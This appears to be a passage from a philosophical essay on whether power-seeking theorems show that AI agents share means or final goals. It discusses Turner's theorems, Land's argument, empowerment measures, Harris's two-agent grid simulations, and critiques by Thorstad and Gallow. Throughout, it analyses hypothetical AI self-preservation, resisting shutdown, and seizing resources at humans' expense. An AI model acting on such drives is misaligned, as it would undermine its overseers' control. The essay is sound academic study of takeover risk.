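Seeing one boat leave the harbour doesn't help us tell whether the boats share a goal, since it has a 0.9 chance of leaving either way. Suppose we see ten boats, and all of them leave. If they share a goal, the probability of this is still 0.9, because either they all leave or none does. If their goals are separate, it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The observation therefore favours a shared goal by only about 2.6 to 1. Someone who had thought a shared goal 1% likely should now think it about 2.5% likely.

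With 100 end states, the two probabilities are 0.99 and about 0.90, so the observation favours a shared goal by only about 1.1 to 1. The table shows how these figures change with the number of end states.

| End states | Probability that one boat leaves | Probability that two boats with separate goals make the same first move | Probability that two boats with separate goals want the same end state | How strongly ten boats all leaving favours a shared goal |
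|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 512 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1.01 to 1 |

With only one island, leaving the harbour gives the boat no more end states than shutting down does, so ten boats with separate goals would be very unlikely to all leave. With 999 islands, almost any goal gives a boat a reason to leave. So the stronger the tendency to seek power, the less we learn about agents' final goals by watching them seek it. This weakens the case for using the theorems as evidence of a shared final goal, because they explain why agents with different goals would behave alike.

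If there are ten end states and a hundred boats all leave, the observation favours a shared goal over separate goals by about 34,000 to 1. But it would be explained slightly better if builders gave their boats all sorts of goals but never built one that prefers shutdown. Every boat would then be certain to leave, however much the boats disagreed about the islands. So when a large fleet behaves unanimously, we have good evidence that its goals are not a random sample of the whole orbit, but we can't conclude that they are the same. In this example, the theorems actually predict that about one boat in ten will shut down, and if even one does while the others leave, the boats can't all share a goal.

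Seeing where the boats stop would be much more informative. Ten boats with separate goals have a one in a billion chance of all finishing in the same end state, while ten boats that share a goal are certain to. If all ten did finish in the same end state, that would be very strong evidence that they agree about which end state is best, though we still wouldn't know why they agree.

But we may have to wait a long time to see where agents stop. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as that gets it more decimals. It might behave just like an agent that cared about people, until destroying them would let it calculate more decimals.

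Inferring shared ends from shared means also confuses parts of a plan with final goals. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but as the LessWrong entry points out, it would be a mistake to conclude that passengers have a drive to buy tickets and would probably buy another if offered one. They bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere. Buying a ticket is part of a plan, and a final goal is what an agent uses to choose between plans. A proof that most optimal policies include the same action therefore does not by itself show what the reward functions have in common.

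### Each kind of convergence without the other

A fleet can easily have instrumental convergence without final-goal convergence. If each of nine boats has a different island as its final goal, all nine still leave the harbour.

Agents can also share a final goal without seeking power. If a thousand boats have the same reward function, and it gives the highest reward for shutting down, they all have the same final goal and none of them leaves the harbour. Agents that came to share a final goal might therefore seek power less than agents with varied goals would, depending on what the shared goal was.

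The theorems hold for both fleets. They count all the members of an orbit, including goals that no boat has. Turner and colleagues say that their results apply even when we know exactly which reward function an agent will optimise. In the fleet of a thousand, we know that every boat prefers shutdown, but nine-tenths of the rearrangements of that reward function would have made the boats leave. The theorems are true whether or not real agents share a final goal, so they can't be evidence for either possibility.

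### The argument from moral insight

This also means that the statistical reading can't refute other arguments for final-goal convergence. The theorems assume that goals can vary, and they don't explain where goals come from. Suppose someone showed, on grounds unrelated to options or power, that every sufficiently intelligent boat ends up preferring the fourth island. The count of the orbit would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the boats. Tarsney accepts this limit, saying that he has not defended the orthogonality thesis or given any reason to regard the final goals of future AI agents as anything close to random.

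One such argument appeals to moral insight. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. People mean a general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, but they mean skill at achieving a given goal when they defend the orthogonality thesis. A general intelligence could also reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and then stop, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

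Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. According to the usual story, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances, but it could not come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. A program that thinks about its power supply is already thinking about more than the game, so they see no reason why it would stop before asking whether the game matters.

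A good challenge starts from instrumental convergence itself. If agents need broad intelligence to discover the shared means, the same intelligence might lead them to reconsider their ends. The theorems avoid this challenge only because they leave out how an agent would find an optimal policy.

Even so, the argument doesn't show that final goals would converge. Müller and Cannon mainly argue that the case for existential risk is unsound, and for that it may be enough that a superintelligence could revise its goals. Convergence would also require agents with different goals to revise them in the same direction. That is at least possible if there are moral truths for them all to discover. Müller and Cannon consider the alternative, that no goal is better than any other and reflection on goals is therefore impossible. They reply that people who rely on this assumption should state and defend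 it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals but doubts that it would often change them. His reason is the same one that Omohundro's chess robot has for guarding its goals. If an AI that maximises paperclips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it could judge the change only by the number of paperclips that would result, and keeping its present goal would nearly always produce more.

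Häggström says much the same about AlphaGo+++. One of the thoughts supposedly beyond it is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the AI's own utility, which depends only on winning at Go, this is false, and great intelligence would help the AI see that. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI could easily see that it is true but wouldn't care.

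He does allow exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip-maker adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and might promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip-maker would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips. The two AIs would end up with the same final goal because of a threat and a bribe. If final goals converged in this way, they would converge on whatever the strongest agent wanted.

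The weak point in Häggström's reply is its assumption that the AI has a fixed final goal to begin with. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip-maximiser couldn't recognise a better goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that this would show that its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He admits that this is somewhat circular. Whether a superintelligence would have a stable final goal is part of the dispute.

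Häggström thinks that moral insight would override an AI's goals only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that even the usual versions of these claims would not be enough. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose an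 AI writes excellent ethics papers, says that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this is possible and say that the AI never sincerely judged that killing was wrong.

Dung's reply is convincing against the claim that moral understanding guarantees moral motivation, but less convincing as an account of how reflection affects humans. People do change their final goals, sometimes knowingly. Bostrom himself mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, though they don't yet. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But many people would say they also value their children for their own sake. Dung's other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect, seems more promising.

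That suggestion is based on how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward function, and a system can become very good at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some programs have learned to go round in circles in a video game because it earned points. If the reward function determines a system's final goal, as Dung tentatively assumes, then skill in such systems does not depend on having particular final goals. But playing a video game well is not the same as handling a wide range of real-world tasks, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train that broader ability with just any reward function. He argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

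There could also be weaker links between intelligence and goals. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, most systems that became superintelligent might pick up moral abilities on the way, even if an immoral superintelligence is possible. Dung's distinction applies here too, because an agent can have moral abilities without wanting to use them. But a claim about what usually happens is harder to answer than a claim about what must happen, because a single imagined counterexample, such as a clever paperclip-maker, doesn't refute it.

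Final goals could also converge partially. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong argued only against a needlessly strong version of final-goal convergence. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal as a point that may move over time and eventually settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, or perhaps in one of several places. If there were three, two agents picked at random would have the same final goal at least a third of the time. How many agents sought power would then depend on what those three goals were, not on how many other goals would have favoured seeking power.

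## The view that power is itself the shared end

If capable agents' final goals did converge on only a few things, power would be an obvious candidate for one of them. Nick Land thinks it is the only one. He holds that the things Omohundro and Bostrom list as means are the final goals of every sufficiently capable agent.

### Land's argument

Land made his case, an argument about where ends come from, in a blog essay called "Against Orthogonality". The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes its central passages in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Readers were commenting on Pollack's post in May 2017, two years before Turner and colleagues published their theorems, so Land wasn't relying on the theorems.

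He starts from Omohundro's drives, which his opponents accept too. They treat the drives as means and think that the final goal comes from somewhere else, such as a programmer. Land denies that there is a "somewhere else". The drives come with being intelligent, and he thinks no other purposes are real. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Any advanced intelligence has Omohundro's drives, whatever else it wants.
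2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." (Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so the claim is that every end began as a means and outgrew its purpose.)
3. Ends have no source outside nature.
4. Therefore Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

Pollack rejects the conclusion but accepts that the second premise may be true. If natural selection alone made us, then altruism, justice, loyalty and love spread because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. People now value these things for their own sake, and hardly anyone thinks of them as ways to reproduce.

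But Pollack's examples also undermine the argument, because justice and love are different ends and neither is on Omohundro's list. If both began as means and came to be valued for themselves, then this process can produce many different ends. A taste for sugar presumably began as a way of getting energy, but someone who loves cake isn't trying to acquire resources. Land's conclusion requires the further claim that only means common to all agents become ends, and human values are evidence against that.

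Pollack calls the third premise a statement of faith, because Land can't know that nature is all there is, though he may be right. Unlike Land, Pollack thinks that if nothing outside nature ranks our goals, we are free to choose any goals, including loving our neighbours. The premise also does little to support Land's view in the case of AI, because programmers are part of nature and may be able to train a system towards a goal that was never a means to anything else the system wanted.

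Others object that Land is trying to derive an "ought" from an "is" by finding common ends in the nature of intelligence. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* attributes this objection both to defenders of orthogonality and to "neorationalists", who hold that reasons can't be reduced to natural causes. The objection has force if Land means, as Pollack thinks he does, that we should welcome a future devoted to intelligence. It doesn't apply to the prediction that advanced agents will all want power, because that isn't a claim about what they ought to want.

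Land also argues from competition, and this argument is stronger. An intelligence that puts everything into improving itself should outgrow one that diverts some of its effort to another goal. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and each increase them by 10% a year, but one then spends 1% of its holdings every year on making paperclips. After a century it has about 37% as much as the other, and after a thousand years about 0.004%.

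A paperclip-maker that foresaw this could put off making paperclips. It would then invest as its rival did and grow just as fast, so competition penalises spending but not the intention to spend later. The paperclip-maker would start making paperclips if the competition ever ended. If it never did, there would be no paperclips, and Land could reasonably say that wanting them had made no difference. So the argument supports the weaker claim that agents with different ends may all behave as if power were their only end, as long as competition is fierce. But an agent or alliance with no serious rivals left could spend its resources however it liked.

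One of Omohundro's drives, to protect final goals from change, is also awkward for Land. An agent that let its other goals disappear until only the drives remained would be acting against that drive. Land answers with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because he has no better guide than intelligence to what he should value.

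Gandhi has other options, though. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that put his values at less risk, or first work out which changes he would regard as improvements. The thought experiment also only works on someone who is already trying to find out what to value. A paperclip-maker isn't, so it would take the pill if it expected more paperclips as a result, and otherwise refuse.

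### Objectives that reward keeping options open

Land doesn't say how to measure what he thinks agents want. Other researchers have proposed precise objectives of this kind for artificial agents, without claiming that all agents would come to share them.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one called empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. The definition uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. If an agent takes the actions A₁ to Aₙ and then makes the observation Oₙ, its empowerment over n steps is

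Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions.

If a panel has eight buttons and each lights its own lamp, you can tell which lamp is lit from which button the agent pressed, so the agent has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If each button instead lit a lamp at random, the agent would have no empowerment, although the lamps would vary just as much. Turner and colleagues note that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about.

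In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a similar idea based on thermodynamics, which they called causal entropic forces. Entropy usually measures how many arrangements a system could be in now. They considered the entropy of the paths it could follow over a coming period τ, and defined a force that pushes the system towards states with more possible futures:

F = T∇S(X, τ)

Here S is the entropy of the paths that start from state X and last for time τ, ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In the simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle, away from the walls that would have cut off some of its paths. A cart with a hinged pole swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, though nobody had given it that task.

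Random events that the agent can't influence add to the entropy of its future paths but not to its empowerment, so of the two, only empowerment specifically measures control.

Both proposals show that designers can give an agent something close to power as its final goal, which the orthogonality thesis already allows. But they give no reason to think that an agent built to want something else would come to want power for its own sake.

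### Keeping options and spending them

An agent that wants options for their own sake behaves differently from one that wants them as a means. In the earlier example of the boat with an anchor, the boat can move from the bay to any of the nine islands in one step or stay where it is, so its one-step empowerment there is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In the harbour it has two possible next states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. On an island or after shutdown, its empowerment is zero.

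If the boat's reward in each state is its empowerment there, it sails into the bay and stays there. It would give up options only to get more of them later. A boat whose goal is to reach the fourth island looks the same at the harbour mouth and sails into the same bay, but it then goes on to the island, where it has no options left.

In the theorems, the first boat's goal is one among many, and under most of the others the boat sails on to an island. Likewise, in the two-room environment, an agent rewarded only in the lower-left state goes left, even though the right room tends to offer more POWER.

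Turner and colleagues also prove that seeking POWER can be a mistake for most goals. In another small environment, the agent has two possible first moves. With uniform random rewards and no discounting, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. An agent that valued POWER for its own sake would choose the first move, but that move is optimal with probability only 1/3. This is possible because POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, while the probability of optimality measures the share of goals that favour each move. They include the example to correct the suspicion that optimal agents seek POWER by definition.

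The agents in the theorems give up power when doing so achieves their goals. But an agent with a goal it can never finish, such as making as many paperclips as possible, may spend a very long time acquiring resources first.

### Different kinds of power

Even if every advanced agent valued power for its own sake, we would still have to ask what each meant by power, because reasonable measures of it sometimes give different results.

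Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead we look. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it differs between odd and even numbers of steps. The same happens with a ferry that leaves its home port for either of two islands and must return at the next step. Starting from home, the ferry can be at either island after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit of empowerment, but only at home after an even number, which gives none. Its empowerment therefore doesn't converge as we look further ahead. By contrast, with uniform random rewards, the ferry's POWER at its home port approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

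Two states can also have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. Suppose a traveller spends one night in one of two towns, then settles for good in one of two houses. In one country, each town has a road to a different house, while in another, each town has roads to both. The traveller has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon in both countries, because there are always two places they could be. But only the second country lets them choose the better town and the better house separately. With uniform random rewards and γ = 0.5, the traveller's POWER is about 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second.

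Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. The traveller would then have 2 bits of empowerment in the second country and only 1 in the first. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is defined in terms of the value the agent can obtain.

Yet POWER has a similar problem, since it depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward function included rewards nothing but shutdown, an agent that wanted POWER defined this way would shut itself down.

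An agent's power also depends on what it knows. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they all have the power to win. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go left, where two end states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three but only one is easy to reach. Each of the other two requires one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰, which an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find. With uniform random rewards, the best end state this agent knows how to reach is worth 2/3 on average on the left and 1/2 on the right, so it has more usable power on the left. For an agent that knows everything, the averages are 2/3 and 3/4, so the right is better.

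Two agents in the same environment could therefore both value power for its own sake and still act in opposite ways, because they knew different things or planned over different periods. A defender of Land's view could reply that people who want happiness also disagree about where to find it. That reply is fair when agents differ only in what they know, but less convincing when they use different measures of power, because then they don't value quite the same thing.

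### Rival claims to power

An agent that wants power must want it for someone, though not necessarily for itself. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work on two-player games in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment behaved adversarially, while agents that maximised it were helpful. If two machines both had the final goal that a particular person be as empowered as possible, they would want the same outcome.

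Land's argument points towards agents that want power for themselves. Omohundro's drives are to preserve oneself and to acquire resources for oneself. One could read Land as saying that intelligence is the shared end wherever it occurs, but competition doesn't favour a superintelligence with that end, because it would gladly hand its resources to a better one and so drop out of the competition. At most, competition might favour groups of copies that looked after each other.

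If every agent's final goal is to have power, the goal is agent-relative: each wants power for itself, so the outcomes they want may be incompatible. Suppose a bay has room for only one boat at a time. Two captains heading for different islands can take turns, because each needs the bay only briefly, but two who want to stay there forever can't both succeed. Agents that seek power as a means can also clash badly, for instance if both need all the steel in the world. But they may be willing to trade it for something they want more, whereas agents that want power for its own sake would accept only more power in return.

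Turner and colleagues conjecture that rivalry is common even when power is only a means. They suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They extrapolate this from theorems about a single agent and don't claim to have proved it.

One agent can have power without another having less. Suppose five friends are ordering a pizza to share. None of them cares much about the toppings, and each will go along with anyone who states a preference. Tarsney understands power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose from. On that definition, all five have complete power over the pizza, because any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for.

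Each friend has complete power over the pizza only because the others defer. If one asked for mushrooms and another insisted on none, at least one of them would turn out to have less power than it seemed. When we work out one friend's options, we hold the behaviour of the other four fixed, so we can find that each of the five has complete power even though they couldn't all use it at once. Similarly, two power-loving machines could both have complete power over the colour of a wall, because neither would lose any options by deferring. But a machine that let the other decide who controlled the electricity supply could lose most of its options. The pizza example is therefore a poor guide to how agents would divide the things that power mostly consists of, such as control of electricity.

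Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more informative about what agents will do if they have a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. That kind of power is especially hard to share. Two agents could both have it only if each would defer to the other about everything, including who controls the resources.

### Two agents in a maze

We can't learn from the theorems how often agents with different goals would clash. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied the question by simulating two agents, a "human" and an "AI", on small grids.

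He first trains the human agent on many random reward functions while the AI moves at random. He then freezes the human's policies and trains the AI against each one to maximize reward functions of its own. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. Finally, he calculates each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, averaging over the pairs of reward functions.

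The first grid is three by three, which gives 81 combinations of positions for the two agents. When their reward functions were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. Positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, even though the agents could share a cell and neither could block the other.

Harris found the same pattern in a maze of 31 cells, with 961 combinations of positions. With short planning horizons, the human had the most POWER when it was at a junction and the AI was at a dead end. The AI also had more POWER at junctions, but the human's position had little effect on the AI's POWER. With longer horizons, more central positions generally gave the most POWER, so which positions were best depended on the agent's planning horizon.

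He then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, which left 930 combinations. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, and their conflict became milder. For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human had little POWER. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris increased the planning horizon.

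Harris regards the results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings he studied, but he also describes them as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. Two features of the design probably increase the conflict. The human can't adapt to the AI, so any freedom the AI has lets it upset plans that the human can no longer change. Rewards also depend on the combination of both agents' positions, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. One could instead look for a pair of policies that neither agent would want to change, but there is often more than one such pair, and then the agents' POWER has no single value.

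Still, these experiments are better evidence about means than about ends. Each agent was trying to collect its own random rewards, not to maximise POWER, which Harris used only to measure how good an agent's position was. Agents with unrelated final goals can become rivals for the same positions without valuing those positions for their own sake.

### What a shared outcome would change

On the small grid, Harris also gave the agents identical reward functions. The correlation between their POWERs then necessarily rose to exactly 1, because both agents received the same rewards at the same moments. He also had the agents share a reward function in some fraction of the draws and have independent ones in the rest. The correlation stayed negative until that fraction reached about 0.2.

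When the reward functions were identical, the human's POWER was about 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and about 0.921 when they swapped places. The AI had learned to respond to the human, but not vice versa, so the AI could make better use of the central position for both of them.

Agents that share a final goal in the sense that they want the same outcome wouldn't care which of them held power, all else being equal. But an agent whose final goal is its own power would give up power only to get more in return.

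Competition for power doesn't prove that agents have different final goals, because agents with the same goal might also compete if they don't trust each other. Two builders who want the same house might compete for the timber if neither knew what the other planned to build. Each would have reason to stay in control in case the other built something else. Harris's model is little help in understanding this kind of mistrust, because the AI in his experiments learns against a fixed human policy.

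## The view that the theorems do not establish even shared means

Bostrom and Land disagree about what capable agents would ultimately want, but both expect such agents to seek power. Several philosophers think nobody has yet shown that such agents would do so.

### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

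- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue certain things) from Goal Realization (those things would help with many goals). Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* about becoming a billionaire. It might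 help him, but he is unlikely to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. To infer that an agent will pursue something useful, we also need to know what else the agent cares about and what it would have to give up.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a premise about how far AI systems will go to achieve their goals. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Even if builders accidentally give AI systems misaligned goals, that doesn't establish the premise. As Thorstad says, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned too. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss.

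He doubts that training will produce such systems. When he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when working on a task.

For the question of shared means, Goal Pursuit matters more than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because agents that each sought a modest amount of power would share a means even if none of them was dangerous. The bank example is less damaging to the theorems than to Bostrom's informal argument, because the reward function in a Markov decision process can include any scruples about robbery, and an optimal policy already accounts for the downsides of each action. The theorems therefore do concern what optimal agents would do, but it is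 less clear that this amounts to seeking power.

### Why avoiding shutdown isn't enough

An earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), calls one common fault "premise shifting". The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems prove other things, such as that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model comes closer, because an agent that strips a region of its resources could kill the people living there. But that result depends on how little the agent cares about the region compared with what it could gain elsewhere. Thorstad regards this as a familiar trade-off between values that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence.

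Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument. Someone might say that we needn't fear an AI that tries to take control, because we could switch it off. It is a good answer that the AI would resist being switched off, but this assumes that the AI was trying to take control. Thorstad notes that shutdown avoidance would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to disempower humanity to stay on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but he finds no extended argument for this.

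He considers two ways of supplying one. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take all the resources it could get. But it might lose options by disempowering humans, since it would have fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value options without wanting them at the expense of everything else. The second is that the theorems show agents seeking POWER, but an agent could seek a better position in order to save the whales.

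This second reply is fair as a point about danger, but as a point about shared means it applies better to some definitions of power than to others. Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue your own ends with no downside, then it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles with no downside would be. Power in this sense also differs from agent to agent. POWER instead averages over many goals, so the claim that agents tend to seek it isn't trivial.

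### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow grants his opponents a good deal. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, assumes that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what she would be likely to choose. Her desires assign a number to each "world", which is a way that everything might turn out. He puts three constraints on the draw:

- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Call the expected value μ.
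- For each world, values above μ are as likely as values equally far below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

For most of his results, he also assumes that a world includes the choice Sia makes, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. He calls decisions of this kind "grand world" decisions. He makes this assumption because he doesn't want to rule out in advance that a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, might dislike stopping to destroy humanity.

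His Proposition 3 is that in a one-off choice, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. This is because reflecting all her desires in μ, so that a world worth μ + 5 becomes worth μ − 5, reverses her preference, and the reflected desires are as likely as the originals.

With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, now assuming that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. An act's expected utility is a weighted average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single draws. The exact formula for its standard deviation is

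σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds. If an act leads to one world for certain, this is σ. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is σ/2. The more predictable act is more likely to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

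In a grand-world choice among n acts, Sia chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act comes close to this minimum if it leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is nearly always close to μ. Such an act is best only when the other n − 1 acts all have expected utilities below μ, and each has a one in two chance of that.

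Gallow also finds a bias towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. She gets one particular world if she changes them and the better of two others if she keeps them. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, though not all.

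The remaining bias is towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day. Each day she can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is the best of the ten with probability 1/10, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10, by the same calculation as in the harbour example, where nine boats in ten left.

Gallow emphasises that one act can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. This is a useful warning about the bias towards predictable acts, but the bias towards later choices can be large, as the example of the prizes shows.

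### Options without survival

Gallow denies that any of this amounts to a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. Sia may not know what she will choose once she is cleverer, so improving her cognition could leave more to chance. Staying alive could do the same if she is very disruptive. Removing humans might make the future more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. Removing them might also leave her with fewer choices later, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

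He uses Russian roulette to separate options from survival. On each turn Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round that kills her with probability 1/6. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most five rounds, she has six plans, since she can stop before any of the five rounds or play them all. Five of the six plans include playing the first round, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she plays that round with probability 5/6.

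The example shows that a bias towards later choices isn't always a bias towards survival. But it works only because the safe option ends the game. Outside such games, an agent that survives usually has more choices to make than one that dies, so the bias Gallow describes would favour survival, as he accepts it may in particular decisions.

### Actions that Gallow's models leave out

A commenter on a draft of the paper objected that its models contain no actions like gaining resources or improving technology, so the models can't show that agents wouldn't take such actions. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. Ordinary actions change the numbers slightly, while improving technology lets later actions change them more. The commenter thought it clear that most random goals would favour improving technology early.

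Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every model and didn't know what would happen in this one. Gaining options early could make more plans available, which would count in favour of doing it, but those plans might also leave more to chance. He was confident only that either of any two complete plans was equally likely to be preferred.

The commenter answered that this was the wrong comparison, because the question is whether the best plan is likely to be one of the many that include improving technology. This is right, as the boats illustrate. For any given boat, shutdown is as likely to rank above the fourth island as below it, yet nine boats in ten leave the harbour.

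But the commenter's own conclusion depends on how the agent's desires relate to one another. Suppose an agent has four actions at each of ten steps, and one of them is to upgrade its tools. It has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, and a quarter of them begin with an upgrade. If each plan is certain to lead to a different world, and the worlds' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, every plan is equally likely to be best. So the agent has a 1/4 chance of upgrading first, the same as for any other action, no matter how good the tools are.

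The upgrade gains an advantage if the agent cares only about where things end up, because better tools can then let it reach results it couldn't reach otherwise. Other commenters raised a related objection to Gallow's independence constraint, arguing that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. The reward functions in Turner and colleagues' theorems link the values of different histories in this way, because a state earns the same reward whichever route the agent took to it. Much of the disagreement about resources therefore depends on whether a random desire can be about every detail of history, as Gallow assumes, or only about certain features of it.

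### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap in Bostrom's argument that doesn't depend on counting goals. As he reconstructs the argument, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but asks what "promotes" means in the second.

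A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this needs a baseline for comparison, and two candidates fail in some cases. The first baseline is the agent doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than the baseline because it is the baseline. The second baseline is the agent not taking the action in question. Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee the job, and the applicant will write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head then promotes the goal, since it guarantees the job, but it doesn't make success more likely, because the applicant would otherwise get the job by writing to the dean.

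Sharadin's solution is that actions promote goals only in comparison with particular alternatives, so an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another. This can make alarming claims much less alarming. For example, whatever Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but his neighbours should worry only if he is likely to face that choice.

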